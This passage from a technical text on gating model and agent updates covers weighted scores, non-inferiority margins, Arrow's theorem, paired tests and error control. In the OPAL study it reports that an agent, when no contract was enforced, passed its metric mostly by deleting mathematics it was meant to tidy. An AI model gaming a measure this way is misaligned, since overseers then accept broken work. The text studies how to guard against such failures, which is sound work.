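A priority order, also called a lexicographic rule, compares checkpoints on the most important score first and uses the next score only to break a tie. If refusal comes first and truthfulness second, B ties with the incumbent at 90 on refusal and then wins on truthfulness, 71 to 70. If truthfulness comes first, C wins, and if reasoning comes first, A wins. Under this rule, no gain on a lower-priority score is worth any loss on a higher-priority one. Exact ties are rare on long tests, so in practice a priority order often uses only the first score.

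If a gate ranks scores by priority and treats close scores as tied, it can cycle through the same checkpoints. Suppose it compares refusal scores first, counts scores within one point as tied, and breaks ties by tool use. Checkpoint X scores 90 on refusal and 50 on tool use, Y scores 89.2 and 60, and Z scores 88.4 and 70. Y replaces X because their refusal scores are tied and Y is better at tool use. Z replaces Y for the same reason. X then replaces Z because its refusal score is more than one point higher. Comparing every candidate's refusal score with one fixed value would prevent this.

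*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes grading records of AI agents' reasoning in two stages. A record must first pass hard gates on faults such as unsupported premises, and only then does its combined score count. That score adds eight measures of quality and subtracts five kinds of fault and cost. The paper warns against optimising the combined score directly, because an agent could offset overclaiming by listing worthless alternative explanations. It also requires anyone reporting the score to include its components and any failed gates.

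Among the four checkpoints, floors of 68 for truthfulness and 88 for refusal remove A and C, and B then wins even with a weight of 0.7 on reasoning. With floors of 60 and 80, all three candidates pass and the same weights pick A. How much hard gates limit the damage from badly chosen weights therefore depends on how high the floors are. Chang and Chang offer no experimental results, but they say the gates would be shown to be "decorative" if removing them led to no more wrong acceptances.

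### One primary objective, with the rest protected

Floors are fixed levels. A non-inferiority rule instead limits how far each protected score may fall below that of another version. Lonkar's procedure, Evidence-Governed Evolution, is the most fully specified example. Let *Q*ᵣ(X) be the average score of version X on component *r* over the whole task population. For each component the procedure calculates a difference:

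- if *r* is a primary objective, Δᵣ = *Q*ᵣ(candidate) − *Q*ᵣ(incumbent);
- if *r* is a protected capability, Δᵣ = *Q*ᵣ(candidate) − *Q*ᵣ(reference).

The reference is a fixed earlier version. The gate accepts the candidate only if

- Δᵣ ≥ δᵣ for at least one primary objective,
- Δᵣ ≥ −εᵣ for every protected capability, and
- the candidate passes every mandatory check, such as limits on its permissions.

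The number δᵣ is the smallest improvement worth having, and εᵣ is the non-inferiority margin. Nobody can observe the true Δᵣ, so the gate uses a cautious lower estimate, which depends on the number of test cases. A candidate can therefore fail because the evidence shows a loss or because there is too little evidence either way. The incumbent stays in both cases, but Lonkar wants the laboratory to record the reason, since an inconclusive candidate may deserve a larger test.

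In the earlier example, with reasoning as the primary objective and margins of two points on the other three scores, only B passed. Its four-point gain would also be enough with δ = 3, but no candidate would pass with δ = 5.

Choosing margins requires a value judgement, just as choosing weights does. A laboratory that set the truthfulness margin at 8 would accept A. But a gain on another score never enlarges the margin. With ε = 2, A would fail even if its reasoning score were 100, whereas under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in reasoning would offset any loss of truthfulness.

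The words "at least one" can let a checkpoint pass despite a loss on another primary objective. If a laboratory names both reasoning and truthfulness as primary objectives but protects only tool use and refusal, A passes because its reasoning gain satisfies the first condition and no condition tests for a loss in truthfulness. Lonkar allows a score to be both primary and protected, with a separate test for each role, and a laboratory with several primary objectives should normally use that option.

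### Replacing the reference

The fixed reference prevents small losses from accumulating, as does the second condition of the relaxed gate in the robot experiment. With a margin of two points, the truthfulness score cannot fall below 68, however many updates the gate accepts.

A fixed reference does not protect later gains, though. If truthfulness rose to 74 over several rounds, the next candidate could drop to 68 and still pass. The longer the reference stays in place, the more improvement a single update can undo. That is a good reason to replace the reference from time to time, but replacing it carelessly brings the drift back.

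Lonkar requires a "bridge test" for each replacement. Call the successive references R₀, R₁, …, R_K. For every protected capability, the new reference must satisfy

*Q*(Rₖ₊₁) − *Q*(Rₖ) ≥ −ρₖ,

where ρₖ is a tolerance set in advance. Any version accepted under the latest reference then satisfies

*Q*(accepted version) − *Q*(R₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K₋₁).

This holds because the total change since R₀ is the sum of the changes from R₀ to R₁, from R₁ to R₂, and so on up to the accepted version. The score falls by at most that step's ρ in each bridge step, and by at most ε in the last step. With a margin of two points and a tolerance of one point for each of three replacements, truthfulness can fall by at most 2 + 3 = 5 points, from 70 to 65.

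The bound grows with every replacement, so it limits the rate of drift but not the total. Setting every ρ to zero would keep truthfulness at 68 or above permanently. But the bridge test also uses a cautious estimate, so a new reference that only equalled the old one would rarely pass.

The argument depends on using the same tests throughout. If the laboratory rewrites its truthfulness test between R₁ and R₂, it can't simply add the differences. Laboratories sometimes replace test sets, for instance when the questions leak into training data, and would then have to run the new test on the old reference as well.

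### Four verdicts instead of two

An accept-or-reject decision doesn't distinguish a candidate that improved without lowering any score from one that only just stayed within its margins. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep this distinction in *OPAL*, where they asked an AI agent to tidy up libraries of mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The candidates were versions of a proof library rather than model checkpoints, but the decision has the same form.

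Each of the 162 tasks had one primary measurement, such as the total length of the code, and five side measurements. A "contract" of eight checks made sure the library still stated and proved its main theorems. The rule gives one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| fail | The candidate breaks the contract or a related integrity check, or a side measurement worsens beyond its budget | 34 |
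| no_gain | The candidate satisfies the contract but improves nothing | 6 |
| tradeoff_pass | The primary measurement improves and any side losses stay within budget | 22 |
| clean_pass | The primary measurement improves with no side losses | 100 |

The 22 trade-off passes, 18% of all passes, would have failed if the budgets had been zero. Side losses occurred in 9 of 14 passes when the task was to reduce the work of checking the proofs, compared with 3 of 45 when the task was to shorten the code. Only one of the 34 failures went over a budget, so the contract accounted for nearly all rejections.

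Liu and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks without the contract, accepting any improvement in the primary measurement and not telling the agent about the other rules. Of the 27 results they accepted, 13 broke the contract, mostly because the agent had deleted some of the mathematics it was supposed to tidy. When the agent knew the rules but nothing enforced them, 2 of 27 accepted results broke the contract. The agent attempted each task only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large. It suggests that part of a hard gate's benefit comes from telling the agent what to preserve.

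If reasoning is the primary objective and every other score has a budget of two points, then of the four checkpoints, B is a clean pass and the other candidates fail. With budgets of eight points, A and C become trade-off passes. A laboratory could accept clean passes automatically and ask a person to decide the rest.

### Capping the probability of a regression

The rules so far judge a candidate that already exists. CARE, a system that Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, describes, has a "transfer gate" that judges a training method before the laboratory uses it again. From the method's earlier effects, the gate predicts how each capability will change. It then seeks to

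maximise E[δ_target] subject to Pr(δⱼ < −ε) ≤ α for every protected capability *j*.

Here δ is the predicted change, E is its expected value, and α is the highest acceptable probability of losing more than ε. Depending on the prediction, the gate reuses the method, adapts it, tries it briefly or rejects it.

Under this rule, uncertainty counts against a method. Suppose ε is two points and α is 5%. If the predicted change in truthfulness follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the chance of losing more than two points is about 9%, and the gate rejects the method. If the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance is about 2%, and the method passes even though its expected result is worse. The cap applies to each capability separately, so with three protected capabilities the chance that at least one regresses could be as high as 15%.

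Lin specified the rule for many capabilities, but the version in the experiments used only the ratio between the final and the best success rate on programming problems. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on how well the caps protect other capabilities.

Requiring a minimum probability of meeting the conditions can also reverse a decision about a candidate that the laboratory has already tested. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) compares two ways of screening changes to an agent's software, both of which allow a small drop in quality. One change passed on its average results, but when the researchers repeatedly resampled those results, it met the conditions only 55% of the time, short of the 70% they required.

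### Rankings alone: Arrow's theorem

A laboratory might hope to do without weights and margins by using only the order in which each metric ranks the checkpoints. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that this has a limit. Arrow's theorem is about voting, but researchers have applied it to benchmarks by treating metrics as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and two metrics, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

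- it works for every possible combination of rankings;
- it produces a complete overall ranking with no cycles;
- if every metric puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking;
- the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives;
- no single metric always decides the result.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found that choosing between models by a majority of metrics can produce cycles. They used a language-model benchmark that covers 57 school and university subjects. In formal logic, they compared three older models on accuracy, speed and output length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on most of these metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. A gate that promoted whichever model won on most metrics could therefore cycle through the three forever. When they searched over accuracy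 and efficiency metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Majority voting also fails on the four checkpoints. B beats A on three of the four scores, but C ties with both A and B at two scores each. This is inconsistent, because if C is level with both, A and B should be level with each other. The vote also doesn't account for the size of each difference, so A's eight-point loss in truthfulness counts the same as its one-point loss in refusal.

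Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a comparison of 15 models on the subject of world history, where it was less accurate than all of them. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects. In the earlier example, adding the failed checkpoint D caused the same problem because the scores were rescaled to fit the pool.

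Arrow's first condition is the easiest to give up, because metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting works, for example, if the number of metrics is odd and the rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The rankings of the candidates are single-peaked in the order A, B, C, with reasoning peaking at A, refusal at B, and tool use and truthfulness at C. Majority voting still produces inconsistent ties between them because there are four metrics, an even number.

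Across 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The vote was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but it was consistent only 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Voting therefore works best when the metrics largely duplicate one another, but a laboratory then has the least need for several scores.

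A gate needs only one acceptable candidate or a reason to keep the incumbent, however, so it can work without a complete ranking. In another collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking and a further 21 had one model that beat every other. Dominance uses only rankings and meets the other conditions, but it leaves A, B and C unranked. This does little harm in a gate, because the incumbent stays whenever the rule produces no result.

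### What cardinal scores escape, and what they cost

Arrow's theorem applies to methods whose only input is rankings. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that one of its axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, excludes cardinal information, meaning the sizes of the differences between scores. Under this axiom, if each metric's order for two models stays the same, their overall order must stay the same, however much the gaps change.

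A weighted sum breaks that condition. Suppose C's tool-use score rises from 70 to 73. The checkpoints' ranking on each metric stays the same, but with equal weights C's total rises to 73.00 and passes B's 72.75. The weighted sum satisfies a looser version of independence, in which the order of two checkpoints depends only on their own scores. With fixed scales and positive weights, it gives a complete ranking without cycles and puts X above Y whenever X scores higher on every metric. No metric is a dictator by design, although a very large weight can nearly make it one.

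Adding up scores requires that a point on one scale be comparable to a point on another. Zhang and Hardt (2024) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a task with a wide spread of scores can dominate an average, and that averages reward progress on tasks where progress is easy. If the laboratory marked reasoning out of 200 and still added up the four scores, A would win with 356 points to B's 355, even though no checkpoint had changed.

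Zhang and Hardt measured how common this kind of fragility is in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They defined diversity as how differently the tasks rank the models. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the irrelevant changes that altered the final ranking most. They added weaker models to the benchmarks that combine rankings, and in those that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This replacement leaves the expected order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the average.

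More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. No benchmark did better than a linear trade-off between two extremes, a benchmark that repeats a single task and is perfectly stable, and one whose tasks rank the models at random. The sensitivity figures describe the worst case that a search could find, so they apply to a laboratory that looks for a scale on which its preferred model wins, but overstate the sensitivity a laboratory would encounter by accident.

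When a gate compares one candidate with the incumbent on fixed scales, adding other models does not change the decision. Weighted sums and the worst-case rule still depend on how each score is scaled. Rescaling a score does not affect dominance, thresholds or non-inferiority margins, because these rules compare each score only with a limit on the same scale, and the limit is rescaled too.

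## Sampling error when a gate tests many capabilities

So far the scores of the four checkpoints have been exact, but a real laboratory can only estimate them from a limited number of prompts. A different set of prompts would have given slightly different scores. Because of this sampling error, the gate may accept a candidate that does not meet its conditions (a false acceptance) or reject one that does (a false rejection). With a fixed set of results, moving the gate's cut-off makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. Testing on more prompts, or making better use of the same ones, can reduce both.

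### Four tests of one fall

Suppose the laboratory measured refusal with 200 harmful prompts per checkpoint. The incumbent refused 180 of them (90%) and C refused 168 (84%). The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 0.0335, or 3.35 points.

C's six-point fall is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, and the verdict depends on the test.

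| The gate blocks C if | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| its measured score is lower at all | 6 points lower | Blocked |
| a one-sided test at the 5% level shows a fall (1.64 standard errors) | 1.8 | Blocked |
| a two-sided test at the 5% level shows a change (1.96 standard errors) | 1.8 | Let through |
| the data cannot rule out a fall of more than two points | The fall could be as large as 11.5 points | Blocked |

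A one-sided test checks only for a fall, which is usually what matters for a protected capability. The tests in the second and third rows pass a candidate unless the data show harm, so a laboratory that tests very little will pass almost anything. The non-inferiority test in the last row reverses the burden of proof, so too little testing favours the incumbent instead.

With 200 prompts, a two-point margin is very hard to meet. A candidate that refuses exactly as often as the incumbent passes only if, by chance, it measures about 2.9 points better, which happens about 16% of the time. The laboratory would need about 4,900 prompts per checkpoint for such a candidate to pass 95% of the time.

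### Paired comparison

The calculation above assumes the two sets of results are independent. If both checkpoints answered the same 200 prompts, the laboratory can compare them prompt by prompt. Prompts on which they agree don't show which is better, so the test uses only the prompts on which they differ. If the checkpoints are equally good, each of these prompts is equally likely to favour either one.

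| Prompts only the incumbent refused | Prompts only C refused | Chance of a result this bad if C is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 8 | 1.8% |
| 29 | 17 | 5.2% |

All three rows have the same totals, 180 and 168 refusals. The first row is strong evidence that C is worse, while the last row is roughly what two unrelated sets of answers would produce.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much pairing helps in practice. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison between two models that each solve about half of them can detect only a difference of 11 points or more. Pairing reduces the minimum detectable difference to 8 points. Also averaging each model's results over many attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, because much of the noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each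 time.

The same method distinguished two training runs that started from one checkpoint. On 500 software tasks, an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between them. A paired analysis put the better run 1.7 standard errors ahead, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. But averaging over checkpoints shows which run is better, so a gate that must approve one particular checkpoint should instead average repeated attempts by that checkpoint.

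*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One cause is counting related items, such as five paraphrases of one question, as independent evidence. If the true standard error were twice the 3.35 points above, C's fall would be only 0.9 standard errors. The same study compares two samples from one model, where any difference must be noise. A laboratory can check its gate the same way, by running the incumbent against itself and counting how often the gate reports a loss.

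*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common error in planning paired tests. Users of sample-size calculators apply the correction for pairing to the variance of one model's score instead of the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. In the study's example, this gives half the 1,028 items that the comparison needs.

### Ten protected capabilities

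A candidate that has harmed nothing can still fail a test by chance. Suppose a gate protects ten capabilities with independent tests, and a harmless candidate passes each test 95% of the time. It passes all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60,

so the gate rejects two harmless candidates in five. The pass rate is higher if the tests tend to fail together.

For a harmless candidate to pass all ten tests 95% of the time, it must pass each one about 99.5% of the time. A one-sided test for a fall would then block only losses of about 2.6 standard errors or more, so C's loss of 1.8 standard errors would no longer trigger a rejection. The correction reduces false rejections by letting larger measured losses pass. In a non-inferiority test, the laboratory would instead have to collect more data.

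The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Holm's procedure is less strict. With ten tests and a 5% error rate, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which lets it detect more real differences. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections and applies them to every pair of models compared, so a user cannot correct only for the comparisons that appear in the report.

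How a gate combines its tests determines whether adding more of them causes more false acceptances or more false rejections. If a candidate needs a gain on only one of five primary objectives, and each independent test has a 5% false positive rate, a candidate with no real gains passes 23% of the time. But if the candidate must also pass a non-inferiority test on every protected capability, a serious loss on one capability goes undetected only when the test for that capability fails to detect it. The chance of this is at most 5%, regardless of the number of other tests. A gate therefore needs to correct its primary tests for multiple comparisons. Its non-inferiority tests don't need this correction to keep the chance of falsely accepting any one candidate at or below 5%, and applying it would cause more false rejections.

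### Reusing a validation set

Correcting for ten capabilities does not account for testing many candidates. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 candidates that are all as good as the incumbent, and each measured difference varies independently with a standard deviation of about 3 points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear 5.6 points ahead by luck.

Reusing a validation set also favours candidates that fit its quirks, especially when developers study one candidate's failures on it before designing the next. Testing on fresh problems removes both effects, provided nobody uses those problems to choose or design the candidate.

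*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the damage on small language models that solved school arithmetic problems. Another model proposed changes to their instructions, and a greedy gate checked each change on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of the accepted changes showed no gain in a separate check on 120 fresh problems, and the smallest model ended 4.9 points worse.

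PACE replaces the greedy rule with a paired test that works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on each problem where exactly one version is right. The stake grows by half if the candidate is right and shrinks by half if the incumbent is. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the laboratory checks the results. The gate can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, which an ordinary test does not allow.

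In the same setting, PACE accepted less than one change per run on average. Its guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so 100 worthless candidates could still produce up to five false acceptances on average. The guarantee also does not cover candidates designed from earlier results on the same problems.

### Sample sizes in Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution, the procedure that combines primary objectives with protected capabilities, has a much stronger guarantee. It limits the chance of even one false acceptance over an unlimited series of candidates. The guarantee requires fresh test items for each candidate, and the developer must not change the candidate once testing begins.

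The guarantee also covers scoring errors. A laboratory may use a fast scorer, such as another language model, that scores some candidates too high. To correct for this, the procedure needs two separate samples for each candidate, one for evaluation and one for calibration. The fast scorer marks the evaluation items. On the calibration items, the laboratory compares the fast scorer's marks with those of a more trusted reference method, such as an exact checking program or a panel of people. It then subtracts a cautious estimate of the excess from the candidate's evaluation score.

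Let α be the total error budget, *R* the number of tests and *j* the candidate's place in the series. Each of the two samples for each test gets an error allowance of

*e* = 3α / (π² *j*² *R*).

The allowances shrink fast enough that they add up to α even over infinitely many candidates. Now let *g* be the spare margin, meaning how far the candidate's true difference lies above the level it has to reach, and let λ be the share of that margin set aside for error in the evaluation sample. These numbers of evaluation items (*n*) and calibration items (*m*) are sufficient:

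*n* ≥ 8 ln(1/*e*) / (λ² *g*²)

*m* ≥ 32 ln(1/*e*) / ((1 − λ)² *g*²)

With α = 0.05, five tests, a spare margin of 0.05 and an even split (λ = 0.5), the first candidate has *e* = 0.00304 and ln(1/*e*) = 5.80. Testing it requires about 74,000 evaluation items and 297,000 calibration items for each metric, or nearly 1.9 million items in all. For the tenth candidate, these counts rise to about 133,000 and 533,000 per metric. If the margin is two points, a harmless candidate has a spare margin of only 0.02, which makes every item count 6.25 times as large.

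These numbers are far larger than most laboratories would need, for several reasons.

- The formulas use Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores lie within a fixed range and so allows for the most variable results possible. Two versions of one model usually agree on most items. If they differed on 10% of them, a standard approximation without calibration would need about 1,200 items to keep both kinds of error at the same 0.3% level.
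- The laboratory has to allow for error twice, once in the cautious estimate and again in case the sample is unlucky. With the numbers above, a candidate with the stated spare margin passes each test at least 99.4% of the time, whereas many studies settle for 80%.
- The procedure divides its error budget among all the tests, including the protected ones, where this is not needed to limit false acceptances.

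Calibration accounts for most of the required items. If an exact checking program marked every item, the laboratory could skip calibration and give evaluation the whole budget and margin, which would reduce the requirement for the first candidate to about 16,300 items per metric. To reduce it further, Lonkar suggests using bounds that account for the observed variance or fixing a limit on the number of candidates.

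The same paper uses a synthetic simulation, with random numbers in place of real candidates, to show what calibration can prevent. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be beneficial (a true gain of 0.25) or harmful (a true loss of 0.10). A candidate needed a gain of at least 0.05 on the primary objective. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of sample size and scorer bias. The table gives the results with 20,000 items in each sample.

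| Scorer's bias towards candidates | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, no calibration | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 |

The result follows from the chosen numbers. A bias of 0.25 makes a loss of 0.10 look like a gain of 0.15, well above the required 0.05, whereas a bias of 0.10 only makes it look like no change. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates, so the uncalibrated gate failed in almost every campaign that had one. But at the smallest sample size, 5,000 items in each sample, the calibrated gate accepted only 53 to 76% of the beneficial candidates, while the uncalibrated gate accepted all of them.

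Calibration also works only if the calibration items resemble the evaluation items. When Lonkar set the bias at 0.25 in evaluation but 0.05 in calibration, the calibrated gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 items in each sample.

### Counting what an update breaks

An average score can rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems it used to solve. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a gate that counts these losses directly. Their agents kept the same language model and revised a written document of instructions. For each proposed edit, SAGE counts the wins *w*, problems that only the edited version solves, and the losses *ℓ*, problems that only the current version solves. It accepts the edit if three conditions hold:

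- *w* − λ*ℓ* > 0, where λ is at least 1 and can make a loss count for more than a win (it is unrelated to the λ above);
- a one-sided paired test finds the wins reliable against the losses;
- the edit breaks no more than a set share of the problems that the current version solves.

When wins and losses count equally, a greedy gate would accept both eight wins with no losses and five wins with three losses, but only the first result passes the paired test at the 5% level.

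The comparison between SAGE and a greedy gate covers five benchmarks and four models, with the same method of proposing edits for both gates. The regression rate is the share of currently solved problems that an accepted edit breaks. Each cell gives the rate under the greedy gate, then under SAGE.

| Model | LiveMath | SpreadsheetBench | SearchQA | OfficeQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 36.5% → 0% | 16.6% → 0% | 4.8% → 3.7% | 42.8% → 0% | 2.5% → 1.9% |
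| GLM-5.2 | 27.5% → 0% | 19.2% → 0% | 2.4% → 2.4% | 38.7% → 0% | 9.6% → 5.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 39.4% → 0% | 13.5% → 0% | 5.9% → 1.3% | 45.6% → 0% | 4.4% → 0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 35.6% → 0% | 20.2% → 0% | 3.0% → 2.7% | 39.0% → 0% | 7.2% → 4.4% |

A gate can reach a regression rate of zero by accepting nothing, so the final scores are more informative than that rate. The final scores were higher under SAGE in all 20 cases, by 8.73 points on average. A version with the paired comparison but no significance test gained 6.20 of those points, which suggests that most of the benefit came from comparing results on individual problems. Wang and colleagues report the scores without error bars, and they tuned the gate's settings on held-out data. Their test controls error for each edit separately, although the validation problems stay the same throughout a run.

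Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, used a simpler limit on losses. Their agents worked with electronic health records and kept a small library of written skills. The gate tested each change to the library on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half passed. It accepted a change only if fixes outnumbered new failures and failures among the previously passed tasks did not rise (the regression budget).

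The gate reran the current library on the same tasks before comparing it with the candidate, because some of the library's earlier passes were lucky. Without the rerun, the gate would penalize the candidate for failures that the current library would also have produced.

With one open-weight model, the full method succeeded on 88.8% of test tasks, compared with 40.6% for an agent without skills. Removing the regression budget lowered the success rate by 7.0 points. Removing the whole gate lowered it by 25.3 points when the system made four proposals at a time, and by 48.7 points when it made one. When the system ran the tests but ignored the results in choosing a change, the success rate was about 70%, so the extra computing does not explain the gain. Each ablation used only three runs, which makes the 7.0-point effect less certain than the effect of removing the whole gate.

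The regression budget has no significance test, and 18 previously passed tasks are too few to detect small losses. A change that broke 5% of such tasks would have about a 40% chance of breaking none of the 18. Even this small check took 411 agent runs for each batch of 48 training tasks.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

A gate designed to avoid even one false acceptance in a long run may accept almost nothing. Gao and colleagues, who counted the greedy gate's mistakes, designed their gate, TRUST, to limit the false evolution rate instead. This rate is the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the incumbent by at least a set tolerance.

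Under this target, each accepted update lets TRUST use a less strict test in later rounds, because one mistake among 20 accepted updates is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also reviews each candidate before the test and assigns more of the error budget to those it judges promising. The guarantee holds even if the language model is wrong.

TRUST draws up to 40 problems per round from a pool of 200, so it often reuses problems. To compensate, it requires stronger evidence from a problem the more likely it is that an earlier round used it. The developer has to choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough. In one test without the correction, 23.33% of accepted updates were not improvements. The largest correction tried reduced this to zero but also reduced the final gain.

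The researchers compared five gates. The table shows three of them, averaged over the study's six combinations of benchmark and model.

| Gate | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.11% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points |

The other two gates limited the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three in 30 runs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also proposes giving each successive update a smaller share of one error budget, so a developer who adopts that design should check that the gate can still accept useful updates.

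TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings in these experiments, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. The evidence for TRUST is therefore mainly experimental, and its lead over PACE is small given only five runs per combination.

The greedy gate can wrongly accept a change on very little evidence. In one case, a proposed change improved the results on four programming problems in the validation set, worsened them on two and left 34 unchanged. The gate accepted the change because the average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, but performance on the separate test problems fell. Even if a change had no real effect, four or more of six changed results would be improvements about a third of the time.

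### When caution costs more than it saves

The cost of a strict gate depends on how often candidates are good and how much each kind of mistake matters. Let π be the share of candidates that are better than the incumbent, *G* their average gain and *L* the average loss from the rest. If the gate accepts a share *a* of the better candidates and *b* of the others, the expected change per candidate is

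π*aG* − (1 − π)*bL*.

Suppose a loose gate accepts 80% of the better candidates and 40% of the others, while a strict gate accepts 20% and 2%. If one candidate in ten is better, the strict gate does better when the average loss from accepting one of the others is more than about 0.18 times the average gain from accepting a better one. If half of the candidates are better, the loss has to be more than about 1.6 times the gain. A strict gate therefore makes sense when most candidates are poor, or when a mistake does a lot of harm and is hard to reverse, as may be the case with refusals of harmful requests. For a small improvement in tool use that is easy to undo, the loose gate may be the better choice.

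In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, TRUST accepted only about one in seven of the improvements it tested, compared with half for the greedy gate, yet finished slightly ahead. But the researchers had deliberately given the starting agents weaknesses that were easy to fix, so a few large improvements were available, and large improvements pass even strict tests. ZayxShawn found that when the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, the greedy gate achieved all of it and PACE achieved about 14 points. ZayxShawn advises against PACE's default settings when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than accepting a bad change.

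*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that accepted only two of the 288 changes that agents proposed to software for solving data-science problems. The gate had 48 validation problems for each group of changes. On separate test problems, between 26 and 39% of the changes appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agents generated them. Some of these apparent successes were probably lucky, since the test estimates were noisy too. But for at least one change, further runs supported a real overall gain of 5.6 points or more on the test problems. The gate had rejected that change because the cautious estimate of its gain on previously failed problems was 3.8 points, below the required 5, although the plain estimate was 14.6.

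A gate can also block all further progress if it counts the maximum allowed loss against every candidate. Suppose an agent fails 4% of its tasks, and the gate allows its results on the other 96% to change by up to 5% on average. If the whole allowance counts as a loss, a candidate must gain more than 4.8 points on the failed tasks, but only 4 points are available. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can remove this limit. Testing still takes more runs as the agent improves, because the remaining gains are smaller. They prove that in the worst case, for a fixed failure rate, the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the gap between the agent's average score and a perfect one.

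## How to check whether the winner depends on the metric

A laboratory can check whether the winner depends on the metric by scoring every candidate on every metric and seeing whether the same one comes first each time. If it has kept the checkpoints, this requires more testing but no more training.

1. Freeze the list of candidates, including the incumbent, and the exact procedure for each metric.
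2. Score every candidate on every metric, using the same test items for all of them.
3. List the winner on each metric.
4. Measure how far the metrics agree, both on the winner and on the whole ranking.
5. Estimate how likely each winner is to stay first on a different sample of test items.
6. Calculate the regret, meaning the points lost on each metric by taking the checkpoint that another metric picked.
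7. Record which candidate the gate chose and why, and which candidates the other metrics would have chosen.

### Freezing the candidates and metrics

The laboratory should fix its metrics, like its roles and margins, before it sees results that could bias the choice. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends also fixing the training budget in advance and reporting every metric for every method. The advice draws on a comparison of five training setups for one language model. A setup called COMBO had the highest accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, but it ranked fourth on the highest reward reached during training, where GSPO ranked first.

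Missing data may explain part of this disagreement. The log used for COMBO's training reward stopped near step 49, although the run continued to step 81. The book also gives conflicting accounts of the accuracy scores. One chapter lists them up to step 80, but according to another, COMBO's later scores were never produced and the comparison holds only up to step 40. An audit should therefore note how much of each run its data cover.

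The laboratory should also freeze the settings of each test. After training, one of Verma's models scored 16.7 points higher than before on competition mathematics when it always chose the most likely next word, but 23.6 points lower than before when it could reason at length before answering. Auditors should treat these as two metrics, and the laboratory should decide in advance which one is closer to how people will use the model.

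### Agreement between metrics

Top-1 agreement is the share of metric pairs in which the same candidate ranks first on both metrics. Among candidates A, B and C, A ranks first on reasoning, B on refusal, and C on both tool use and truthfulness. Only one of the six pairs, tool use and truthfulness, has the same winner, so top-1 agreement is 1/6, or 17%.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares whole rankings. For every pair of candidates, it checks whether two metrics put them in the same order:

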